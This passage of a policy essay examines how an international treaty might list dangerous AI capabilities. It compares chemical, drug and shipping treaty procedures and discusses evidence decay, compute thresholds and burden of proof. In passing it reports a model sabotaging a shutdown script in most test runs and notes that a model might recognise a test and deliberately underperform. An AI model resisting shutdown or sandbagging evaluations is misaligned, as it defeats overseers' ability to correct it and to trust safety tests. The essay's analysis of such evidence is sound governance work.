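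A committee would therefore have to decide how long a task the listed danger involves, then count the doublings between that and what models can do now. Kwa and colleagues chose a month of work, 167 hours, as a level at which they could not rule out catastrophic harm. Reaching it from a 40-hour working week takes about two doublings, or 8 months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one. A proposal filed in December 2026 would not have a risk profile by then. For the 2031 vote to come before models reached that level, the doubling time would have to be longer than 25 months, more than three times the slowest estimate in the table.

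## Which findings are still true when the decision comes

If a government proposed an AI capability in December 2026 and the Stockholm timetable applied, the parties would vote in 2031 on evidence more than four years old. This suggests a simple argument against listing AI capabilities at all:

1. A listing takes about four years at best, from the committee's first examination to the day the controls bind most countries.
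2. AI test results go out of date within months.
3. A listing is sound only if its evidence is still valid when the controls take effect.
4. Treaties therefore cannot list AI capabilities on the basis of test results.

The four-year figure is right for the Stockholm Convention, although negotiators could write a faster procedure.

A score may no longer describe the best model but still be correct about the model that earned it, so the claim that results go out of date within months is too broad. Iacono likewise argues that a dated research result remains evidence about the system tested, though it supports a narrower range of conclusions. Iacono expects rankings and statements about what AI can or cannot do to go out of date fastest, and findings about people and institutions to last longer. Nobody has tested this classification, and it groups "can" statements with "cannot" statements, although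 they age very differently.

The third premise is mistaken because a test result can become outdated while the claim the listing depends on remains true. Suppose a committee lists the ability to break into a company network because a 2026 model managed it in three of ten attempts. If the models of 2030 succeed every time, the old score is out of date, but the reason for the listing is stronger. So whether the conclusion follows for a given listing decision depends on which claim that decision requires.

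### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | What could make it false later |
|---|---|---|
| This model did X under these conditions | Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts | Nothing, unless the test was faulty |
| Some system can do X | Some AI system can carry out that attack from start to finish | The loss of every system with the ability |
| No system can do X | No AI system can complete the "Cooling Tower" attack | One new model, or a better attempt with an old one |
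| X gives more help than other available means | Beginners do better in the laboratory with AI than with the internet alone | Better AI, better alternatives or more skilled users |

A finding about what one model did stays true even if the model is retired. For example, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs under one set of instructions. But a committee can learn little about later systems from such a finding alone.

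One example is enough to show that some system can do a given task. Newer models usually keep the abilities of older ones, and other developers build models that match them, often within a year. By the time of a vote, more systems will probably have the ability than when the committee first heard of it.

To show that no system can do X, a committee would have to consider every system, including unreleased ones, and every way of prompting them. A single success disproves the claim. No model had completed the "Cooling Tower" attack until a newer version of Mythos Preview did. In the replay of the chlorinated paraffins timetable, the claim that no AI system could do a day's software work was true at the screening and probably false before the controls took effect.

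The claim is also hard to establish. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes showing what a system can do from showing what it "cannot be made to do", and most safety questions require the second. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement by an international group of researchers, current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability.

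Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result is worth. Suppose a model gives harmful answers at one of two possible rates, and testers send it n prompts without getting a harmful answer. The result multiplies the odds that the model has the higher rate by:

((1 − higher rate) ÷ (1 − lower rate))ⁿ

A multiplier close to 1 means that the result should barely change the committee's probabilities. For rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the multiplier is 0.77 if testers get no harmful answers from 520 prompts, the size of a well-known safety benchmark called AdvBench. A committee that started at 50% for each rate should lower its probability for the higher one to only about 44%. If the testers had got one harmful answer, that probability would have risen to about 61%.

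A clean result is much better evidence when the harm is common. If the two possible rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same 520 clean answers lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. One harmful answer among the 520 would still favour the lower rate, because the higher rate would be expected to produce about five. But if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half of it, 100,000 clean answers would reduce the odds of the higher rate by less than half.

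Better testing methods help more than longer lists of prompts. If a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 1-in-1,000 case. Kaur assumes that the trials are roughly independent, which may not hold if a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. Even a strong clean result applies only to the model tested, so its successor needs a new test.

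The amount of help AI gives beyond other available means can rise or fall over time. In a comparison like the Boston biology trial, better models would improve the results of the group with AI, but better videos and search engines would improve those of the group without it. Once anyone can download a model that gives the same help as a company's closed model, the finding that the closed model gives extra help can become false, even though more people have the ability than before. A committee that listed only models offering extra help could then drop a model just as its ability became common.

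Committees will have few of these comparisons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes full studies of AI's effect on weapons development as rare, expensive, and limited by law and ethics. Most evaluations test one tool at a time, but a real project might use several, so it is unclear whether these evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk. Researchers disagree about whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or lets beginners do things they could not do before.

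### Adding, refusing, removing and exempting

To add a capability to a list, a committee needs to know that some system has it and that it can cause serious harm. The committee usually leaves a capability off because no system seems to have it yet. It removes one based on evidence that the capability is no longer dangerous, and exempts a system based on evidence that the system lacks the capability or that its safeguards work. Newer models and better testing tend to confirm the case for adding a capability, but they can overturn the case for the other three decisions.

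Evidence for adding a capability to a treaty's list stays reliable longer than evidence for leaving it off, removing it or granting an exemption. If a committee found four years ago that a model could do X, delegates mainly need to check whether anything has happened since to undermine the finding. They should give almost no weight to a four-year-old finding that no model could do X. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, would treat expired evidence as "uncertain, not disproved", and a treaty could do the same with an old refusal to list.

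This matters less for chemicals, whose properties do not change. But an AI committee's decision to reject a proposal can be correct in September and out of date by the following spring.

Evidence that stays true can still come too late, as it would have for AI that can do a day's software work. Old evidence is more useful for deciding whether to list a capability than for deciding how strictly to control it. A 2026 test showing that a model can break into an undefended network may be a good reason for a listing, but security rules designed for that model could be too weak for a later one that can get past human defenders.

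### When evidence of danger goes out of date

A company can withdraw the model that had the ability, as Anthropic briefly did with Fable 5. The public cannot use a withdrawn model, but the company still has the weights and can restore access. The claim that some system can do X would become false only if nobody kept a copy and nobody built another model with the same ability, which is very unlikely for a model that people have downloaded.

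A company can also strengthen a model's safeguards. The public version may then refuse requests it answered in earlier tests, although it still has the ability. Whether this changes the case for listing depends on the wording of the annex. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, distinguish capability thresholds, which take safeguards into account, from red lines, which rule out a capability whatever the safeguards. Under a red line, evidence of the capability still counts after the safeguards improve. If the annex takes safeguards into account, better ones can make old evidence of danger inaccurate, and a new way around them can make it accurate again.

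Some evidence was never sound. Models passed some of the faulty problems in SWE-Bench Pro, so their scores may have overstated what they could do. A committee would do better to rely on a demonstration that others have reproduced and that comes with full records of what the model did. By Kaur's formula, if a procedure wrongly finds an ability in 5% of models that lack it, a positive finding multiplies the odds of the ability by 20. Repeating the demonstration guards against a chance result but not against a marking error, which the second run would share.

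Better defences can make a dangerous ability harmless. Once a software maker fixes a flaw that an AI system has found and users install the update, knowing about the flaw no longer helps an attacker. AI systems could keep the ability to exploit old flaws long after that ability stopped being a good reason to control them. But evidence that defences work doesn't last either, because the next model may find flaws that the defenders missed.

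In all these cases, relying on old evidence would leave the controls too strict. Companies would have to guard against dangers that had passed, and people would lose useful tools. Old evidence of danger deserves more trust than old evidence of safety, but a list still needs a way to remove items.

### What the annex should name

How long the evidence lasts also depends on what the parties list. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and international rules on advanced AI largely agree on methods, such as risk assessment and disclosure, but differ on what to govern. A treaty could choose from at least five options for what to list.

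| The annex names | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| A model | Its successor is not on the list |
| A score on a particular test | The test saturates, leaks or turns out to be faulty |
| A capability, defined by what it lets people do | No single test settles whether a system has it |
| An amount of training compute | The amount needed for a given ability keeps falling |
| A developer above a certain size | Smaller developers may build dangerous models |

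**A named model** is the closest AI equivalent of a chemical with a registry number, but companies often retire a model before a committee on the Stockholm timetable could finish reviewing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers variants by listing whole families of Novichok nerve agents. A laboratory can check the structure that defines a chemical family, but two models sold under the same name may have little else in common. Listing by name makes most sense for open-weight models, since copies stay in use for years.

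**A score on a named test** is less precise than it looks, because it depends on how people run the test. A developer who wanted to stay off the list could choose whichever test software gave the lower score. The parties would also need an amendment whenever a test stopped being useful.

**Defining a capability by what it lets people do** avoids both problems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives an example in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025): a system that can provide clear instructions for making highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. The description mentions no test, model or training method, so it will still make sense when the technology changes. But someone has to decide whether a particular system fits the description, and the evidence for that has the usual problems.

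The European Union's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. This definition never goes out of date, but a treaty that used it could stop covering models that are still dangerous. A model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2027 could still do so in 2032, when it might be far behind the most advanced models.

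### How compute thresholds wear away

**Training compute** is the number of calculations a company uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. A US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 1047 would have used the same number, but the governor vetoed the bill (*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, 2024).

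The main attraction of compute is that a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts training a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, limits compute in its draft treaty for this reason. MIRI's researchers say in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that they would ideally limit capabilities directly. But nobody knows a model's capabilities until it has been trained, and by then it may be too late. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

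Every year, better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed for a given ability. An older estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, puts the reduction at threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold for models released between 2023 and 2025. The table applies some of these rates to a four-year listing procedure.

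| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Reduction over two years | Reduction over four years | Operations needed after four years for what takes 10²⁶ now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Epoch's range) | 4 times | 16 times | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times (older estimate) | 9 times | 81 times | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 times (Epoch's best guess) | 100 times | 10,000 times | 10²² |
| 16 times (low end of MIRI's estimate) | 256 times | about 65,000 times | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

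By Epoch's best guess, a threshold of 10²⁶ that seemed right at screening would be 10,000 times too high when the controls took effect. Even MIRI's much lower limits are based on the assumption that the agreement takes effect within one or two years.

The larger estimates deserve little weight. Published estimates of how fast compute requirements fall range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and Epoch AI points out that they rely on few models and doubtful statistical assumptions. Developers also achieve some of the reduction by training small models on the output of larger ones. If a treaty prevented anyone from building the larger models, compute requirements might fall more slowly. MIRI's proposed agreement would also restrict research on new algorithms and allow monitored training runs to use only algorithms that predate it.

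A compute threshold can miss a powerful model from the start. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and do better with more time. The smaller one, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little training compute for the bill to have covered it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that compute rules worked best when companies improved their models mainly by training larger ones, because regulators could track the chips and energy this took.

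Companies can also dispute how to count compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could leave out much of their work if the rules ignored repeated calculations and abandoned versions of a model. A treaty would have to settle these questions in advance, and new training methods would keep raising others.

### Regulating the developer

The o1-mini case comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* argues that laws on advanced AI should apply mainly to large developers, not to particular models or uses. Its sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

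Governments often regulate drugs one product at a time, because drug development is slow and a pill doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Chemical treaties take the same approach. Many financial rules instead depend on the size of the institution, because a bank changes its products constantly and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. AI looks more like banking, because a company can change a model or its safeguards at any time.

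Some dangers have little to do with any single model. A company could let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm. It could have a capable agent that knows nothing about biological threats and a weaker model that knows about them, and using the two together might be dangerous. Rules that apply to companies rather than models would also avoid arguments about when an updated model counts as a new one. A company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in its systems.

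Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to using dangerous capabilities as the trigger for regulation. Researchers still disagree about what the dangerous properties are and how to measure them, and these properties are hardest to assess during training, when they are likely to emerge. Companies would also have a reason not to look for them if finding one brought a company under the law.

A company could try to stay below the limit by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this using methods they already apply to banks and employers, and there would be few companies to watch. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities might spread to many smaller developers. In that case, they say, rules for the largest companies would still be necessary but not enough, and they have no good answer for the smaller developers.

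This is a bigger problem for a treaty than for a national law. The open-weight models that catch up with the leaders within months may come from companies that spend much less. Governments would also need to agree on how to count the spending of state laboratories and of companies that do not publish accounts. Still, listing companies by spending is the only one of the five options that needs no evidence about what AI systems can do, and a list of large companies would probably change much less in four years than a list of models. The treaty would then have to require the listed companies to produce that evidence.

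Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts on several of these options in September and October 2024. Of the 379 experts they invited, 166 responded, rating statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| The limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
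| Compute should not be used alone to decide that a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be red lines | 1.01 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need closer scrutiny | 0.68 |
| There should be compute thresholds | 0.28 |

The experts disagreed about compute thresholds more than about any other subject. Respondents from companies gave an average score of −0.17 to using thresholds to select systems for closer scrutiny, while everyone else averaged 0.79. The researchers call their results suggestive and admit that the questions may have implied that thresholds are a good idea. The survey began the same month OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so few of the experts can have fully considered them.

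The ratings support an approach that also suits a slow treaty. The annex would list capabilities in words, because verbal descriptions go out of date slowly. Limits on compute and company size would decide only which developers have to submit their models for testing. If those limits were somewhat out of date, testers would examine a few models too many or too few, but the list would still be right.

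### Who has to prove it

Under the Stockholm Convention, countries can keep using a chemical until the committee has enough evidence against it and the parties vote, so delay and doubt favour whoever wants to use it. The committee's dispute over the brominated dioxins was partly about which side bore the burden of proof.

The 1996 protocol to the London Convention reversed the burden of proof for dumping waste at sea. The 1972 convention let governments permit the dumping of anything that its annexes did not ban. The protocol bans all dumping except for a short list of materials, such as dredged sediment and fish waste, and even those need a permit. Anyone who wants to dump something else has to persuade the parties to add it to the list.

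An AI treaty could do the same for developers above a compute or spending limit. To get permission to release a model, a developer would have to show that it lacked the listed capabilities or that its safeguards contained them. These claims go out of date fastest, so old evidence would count against the developer. The developer would have to test again if the results came from an earlier version or from methods that had since been improved, so a gap in the evidence would delay the release rather than the controls.

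This would also weaken the incentive that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan, because a developer that avoided looking for dangerous abilities would not get permission. But it would give developers a reason to run weak tests that their models were sure to pass. In the survey, experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and favoured having accredited third parties check whether systems exceed them (1.28). Those testers would need much more time than the few days companies often give them now.

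Developers might be unable to prove what the treaty required. By Kaur's calculation, no practical number of prompts can show that a very rare harm is absent, so a treaty that required this proof would amount to a ban. A ban would fit the aim of MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which is to stop progress towards superintelligence, but the governments that host the leading companies probably would not want one. Kaur proposes relying on other kinds of evidence for rare harms. A treaty could accept a safety case, a structured argument that combines test results with evidence about safeguards, security and monitoring. The parties would have to decide how convincing the argument must be, and they would probably disagree about that as much as the chemicals committee does about harm.

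A developer that waited a year for the next committee meeting would then be releasing an outdated product. Companies would press for quick decisions, and governments might respond by approving models without much scrutiny. A more modest version would reverse the burden of proof only for exemptions, which parties to the Stockholm Convention can currently request without giving a reason.

Whichever version the parties chose, developers would need to ask permission before releasing a model's weights, because refusing permission afterwards wouldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.

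## Shortening the procedure

An AI treaty would not have to copy the Stockholm Convention's four-year timetable, because several older treaties have faster procedures. Under some, a new entry can bind every party about a year after a government proposes it, and under one, it binds each government on the day that government receives notice. The drafters saved most of the time by limiting states' ability to delay changes they oppose.

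### Faster routes in older treaties

An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention fails if a single state votes against it, and it takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it. Changes to the lists of chemicals follow a simpler procedure under *Article XV*. A state sends its proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention. The Director-General evaluates the proposal within the first 60 days, and the Executive Council, made up of 41 of the parties, makes a recommendation within 90. Every party then has 90 days to object. If none does, the change binds all of them 180 days after the Director-General notifies them, so an undisputed listing takes about 360 days at most.

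A single objection can delay a listing but can't veto it. The proposal goes to the next yearly conference of all the parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) has a fast route for tightening controls, called an adjustment. The secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment at least six months before a meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, provided that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally binds every party six months after the UN sends out the text, and no party can opt out.

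In September 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol voted to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of refrigerant gases. The new dates became binding on 14 May 2008, just under eight months later (IISD, 2008). The parties' adjustments of June 1990 and December 1995 also took about eight months to become binding, based on the dates in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

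Adjustments work only for substances already on the lists. To add a new group of substances, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. In October 2016 they agreed to add HFCs, the gases that had replaced HCFCs, and the amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019, according to the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). An AI treaty with the same division could quickly lower a limit on training compute, which would help because such limits soon go out of date, but adding a new capability would still take years.

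The 1961 UN drug convention, which covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis, has the quickest listing procedure on paper. A government or the World Health Organization (WHO) notifies the UN about a drug, and WHO's experts assess it. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states, then decides by simple majority. Its decision binds each party on the day that party receives the notice. A party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision, but the controls apply in the meantime.

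The Commission can also act before WHO has finished. Under provisional control, it tells governments to treat the drug as if it were on Schedule I, the main list of strictly controlled drugs, until the Commission makes a final decision.

Carfentanil, an opioid about 100 times as strong as fentanyl, shows how fast the ordinary route can be. It began killing large numbers of drug users in North America in 2016, more than a year before WHO's experts reviewed it in November 2017. The Commission listed it about four months after the review, in March 2018.

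The 1971 convention, on drugs such as LSD and amphetamines, gives governments more protection. A listing needs the votes of two thirds of the Commission's members and takes effect 180 days after the notice, and a government can refuse some of the controls in exceptional circumstances. Governments only have to consider provisional control. WHO's experts reviewed the stimulant mephedrone in June 2014, and the Commission listed it in March 2015, almost five years after Britain banned it.

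Shipping treaties treat a government's failure to object to an amendment as acceptance. Under the 1960 version of the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), an amendment took effect only when two thirds of governments had accepted it. Governments were so slow to accept amendments that they negotiated a new convention in 1974, which introduced tacit acceptance for the technical rules. Governments adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority and set a period of at least a year for objections. The amendment fails only if more than a third of governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise, it enters into force six months after the objection period ends for every government that did not object.

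After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this route for new security rules for ships and ports, which they adopted on 12 December 2002. The objection period ended on 1 January 2004, and the rules became binding on 1 July 2004.

| Route | Vote needed | What one objecting state can do | From vote to binding rule | Dated case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Convention, listing | three quarters, if consensus fails | opt out | 15 to 21 months | UV-328: May 2023 to February 2025 |
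| Chemical Weapons Convention, change to the lists | none if nobody objects; otherwise two thirds, if consensus fails | delay the decision until the next conference | 180 days after notice | Novichok agents: November 2019 to June 2020 |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | two thirds, if consensus fails, with majorities of both groups of countries | nothing | 6 months after notice | HCFCs: September 2007 to May 2008 |
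| 1961 drug convention | simple majority of the Commission | ask for a review while the controls apply | day of receiving the notice | carfentanil: vote in March 2018 |
| 1971 drug convention | two thirds of the Commission | refuse some of the controls | 180 days after notice | mephedrone: vote in March 2015 |
| SOLAS, tacit acceptance | two thirds | opt out | at least 18 months | port security rules: December 2002 to July 2004 |

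### How the Novichok agents reached the list

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed their lists after an attempted murder. On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. OPCW staff took their own samples and confirmed which chemical the attacker had used in a report of 12 April. At the end of June two people in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same poison, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

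The attack was illegal even though Novichoks were not on any list, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical to harm people, a principle known as the general-purpose criterion. The lists determine which chemicals governments have to declare and which laboratories inspectors visit.

Western governments had known about Novichoks since the 1990s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that these governments kept the agents out of the treaty negotiations to protect their sources and to avoid publicising a new kind of weapon. Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet chemist, later published the structures in a book. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that the OPCW's scientific advisers looked into the subject in 2011 but could not confirm what had been published.

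Even after the Salisbury attack, more than seven months passed before anyone proposed a listing. Guatemala raised the possibility on 4 April 2018, and two weeks later Russia itself suggested that the Director-General draft a change. But the Director-General could not start the procedure, because only a party can make a proposal. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing two families of Novichoks on 16 October.

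The Director-General's evaluation came out on 14 December 2018, 59 days after the proposal. On 14 January 2019, the last day of its 90-day limit, the Executive Council recommended the listing by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision without blocking it, and its mission in The Hague called the proposal politically motivated, as Sanders-Zakre (2019) reported in *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List*.

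Russia had meanwhile proposed five groups of chemicals of its own. Three overlapped with the Novichoks or extended them, and a fourth covered carbamates, a different kind of nerve agent that the United States had studied in the Cold War. The OPCW's staff doubted that the fifth group met the criteria. Russia would not drop it, so the Council rejected the whole package on 25 February.

On 9 April, five days before the period for objections ended, Russia objected to the American, Canadian and Dutch proposal. Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal, so both proposals had to wait for the annual conference in November. At the end of April, Russia offered to merge them, but the three sponsors refused and wanted separate decisions. In September, Russia dropped the fifth group from its proposal.

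The conference adopted both proposals together by consensus in a few seconds on 27 November 2019, according to CBW Events' daily reports, *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019). The Director-General notified governments on 10 December, and the listing became binding 180 days later, on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

| Period | Days | What determined its length |
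|---|---|---|
| Attack to first proposal | 226 | laboratory work and politics, with no deadline |
| Proposal to Council recommendation | 90 | rule: at most 90 days |
| Recommendation to objections | 85 | rule: 90 days to object |
| Objections to the conference's vote | 232 | negotiations and the date of the yearly conference |
| Vote to notification | 13 | paperwork |
| Notification to binding rule | 180 | rule: 180 days |
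| Total | 826 | |

The rules account for 355 of the 826 days, or 43%. Politics took up most of the other 471, although laboratories needed some of the time before the proposal, and the objections might have come to a vote sooner if the conference had met more often. Halving every period fixed by the rules would have saved about six months, and the listing would still have taken 21 months. Without the objections, the listing would have become binding around mid-October 2019, about eight months earlier than it did.

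The delay did not weaken the evidence, because a laboratory could have identified the poison just as well in 2020 as in 2018. The parties therefore had time to negotiate. If the evidence had concerned an AI model, the company could have replaced the model twice by then.

In August 2020, two months after the parties added new chemicals to the list, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was not on it. According to Kelle, its structure combined features of several of the added chemicals. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned that April that the new entries left out whole families of Novichoks and carbamates. If chemists can miss close relatives of a known poison, a committee that lists AI capabilities should expect to miss some too. A general ban on harmful use would still cover the capabilities it missed.

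### Chrysotile and the cost of consensus

The Rotterdam Convention shows that listings can deadlock when objectors have a veto. Listing a chemical in its Annex III does not ban it. Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos as countries resist transparency* (2025) explains that exporters must go through a consent procedure before trading a listed chemical. An expert committee recommends chemicals, as under the Stockholm Convention, but the parties can add them only by consensus.

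Chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes cancer, and the review committee has recommended listing it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that it has been on the conference's agenda for 20 years, longer than any other chemical the committee has recommended. The Insurance Journal (2011) reported that a UN spokesman had named Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam among the countries that had problems with listing it.

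Eight years later, several of the objectors had changed, but chrysotile was still kept off the list. In *Rotterdam Convention Meeting Concludes in Favour of Chrysotile Asbestos* (2019), the International Alliance of Trade Union Organisations "Chrysotile" thanked ten countries for this: Russia, Syria, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, Venezuela, Pakistan, India, Iran and Cuba. Canada, Ukraine and Vietnam were not among them. The alliance promotes chrysotile, which it calls the safest commercial fibre, so it had no reason to hide who its allies were.

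In 2025 the Rotterdam parties added only two of the ten chemicals that the committee had recommended, according to an EU document published by the Austrian Parliament. The eight they left off included chrysotile, mercury and the insecticide chlorpyrifos. Russia and Kyrgyzstan opposed listing mercury, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports. At the same two-week meeting in Geneva, the parties to the Stockholm Convention agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos with some exemptions, but the Rotterdam parties could not agree to put it through the consent procedure.

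Stockholm's parties also try for consensus, but if that fails they can decide by a three-quarters majority. A government that can be outvoted has more reason to bargain than one that can wait behind a veto. The voting rule is probably only part of the explanation, because the exemptions also made it easier for reluctant countries to accept the Stockholm listing.

Listing a chemical under the Rotterdam Convention is quick once the parties agree. They agreed to list the pesticide carbosulfan in May 2025, and the listing became binding on 22 October, less than six months later. Shorter deadlines would not have helped with chrysotile, because the parties have not agreed to list it.

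The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 states coordinate export controls on arms and on technology with military uses, also works by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the arrangement's control lists, and concludes that rapid progress in AI may require institutions that can adapt quickly. The lists already cover some advanced electronics and software, so a deadlock there may be a better guide to AI than a deadlock over asbestos.

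### What shorter deadlines would cost

Shorter deadlines would leave reviewers less time to find mistakes. The Novichok case suggests that a short review can work, because the OPCW's staff needed only about two months to question the fifth Russian group. But their task was easier than that of most committees. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, and the OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found none for Novichoks, so nobody had to find out which industries a listing would harm.

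An AI system that finds flaws in software is as useful to the people who fix them as to attackers, so its review would look more like those of the Stockholm Convention. Those reviews take longer, and the committee still missed some uses that the parties later had to exempt. Even for the Novichok and carbamate listings, the US Commerce Department asked companies in August 2019 about effects on legitimate business, seven months after the Council's recommendation.

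A committee in a hurry could also accept a bad test. A 60-day review in the spring of 2026 could easily have endorsed SWE-Bench Pro, the coding benchmark that OpenAI stopped recommending that July. The OPCW did not have this problem in Salisbury, because several laboratories could analyse the same samples and check each other's results.

These objections apply mainly to scores and to permanent, strict controls. If a listing relied on a demonstrated ability that other testers had reproduced, a faulty benchmark would do less damage. Parties could also begin with light duties, such as reporting and testing, and decide later on exemptions and tighter rules. Companies might then provide information, since some only discover that a rule affects them once it exists.

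State consent is harder to deal with. Governments accept the fast routes partly because those routes limit how much power they give up. Under the Montreal Protocol, a government can be outvoted on the pace of a phase-out but not on whether to control a new gas. Governments give up more under the drug conventions, where 53 of them decide for all the parties. But the parties had already agreed that addictive drugs need control and that doctors should help decide which ones.

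The United States and China have not agreed on anything similar for AI, and they might never sign a treaty that let other countries outvote them. An opt-out could persuade them to join, but it would weaken controls on AI more than it weakens controls on chemicals. If one chemical-producing country opts out of a Stockholm listing, the others still cut pollution, whereas if the United States opted out of a listed AI capability, most of the leading companies would be outside the controls.

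The SOLAS tonnage rule is a possible compromise because it gives countries with large fleets more weight without giving every country a veto. A treaty could count computing power instead of tonnage, but the United States has so much of the industry that it might reach a 50% threshold by itself, which would give it a veto. Montreal's separate majorities avoid this by protecting groups of countries, but if a protocol put two AI powers in their own group, each would have a veto.

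Outvoting a powerful state has drawbacks even when the rules allow it. In June 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention called a special session and voted to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. China, Iran, Russia and Syria were still contesting the decision at the November 2019 conference, where the next year's budget also had to go to a vote and passed by 106 to 19. By contrast, nobody spoke against the Novichok listing, because the parties adopted most of Russia's own proposal alongside it. The 232 days between the objections and the vote therefore produced real support for the listing.

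Richard Guthrie, who wrote the CBW Events reports, argues in his personal reflections on the conference that consensus is impossible when a state is breaking the treaty, since that state will never agree to measures against itself. Parties then have to choose between upholding the treaty's main prohibitions and deciding by consensus. An AI treaty would face this choice if one of its members was secretly building a system that the others wanted to list.

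The OPCW's rule is a reasonable middle course for AI. One objection would force a vote but would not prevent a listing. Its weakness is that the wait for the conference can last most of a year. A treaty could require a special session within, say, two months of an objection. That would leave less time for bargaining like that which won Russia's agreement, so more decisions would end in contested votes.

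Governments also need time to apply a new rule at home. The Novichok listing required little of most of them, because few had laboratories working with the agents. Yet Canada was slow by its own records, even though it had co-sponsored the proposal. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the change entered into force for Canada, eight months after it became binding on every party under Article XV.

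The few countries where large developers are based would do most of the work of applying an AI listing. Those countries could pass a law in advance that lets a regulator enforce whatever the parties list, so that each new entry would not need its own act of parliament. Listings of open-weight models would be harder to apply, because people in every country can download them.

With a fast procedure, the wrong item can be listed and then stay listed. The 1961 drug convention placed cannabis on Schedule IV, which is for especially dangerous drugs with little medical value. In January 2019 WHO recommended taking it off that schedule. The Commission postponed the vote until December 2020, when it agreed by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. Cannabis had by then been on Schedule IV for 59 years, although the change could take effect immediately.

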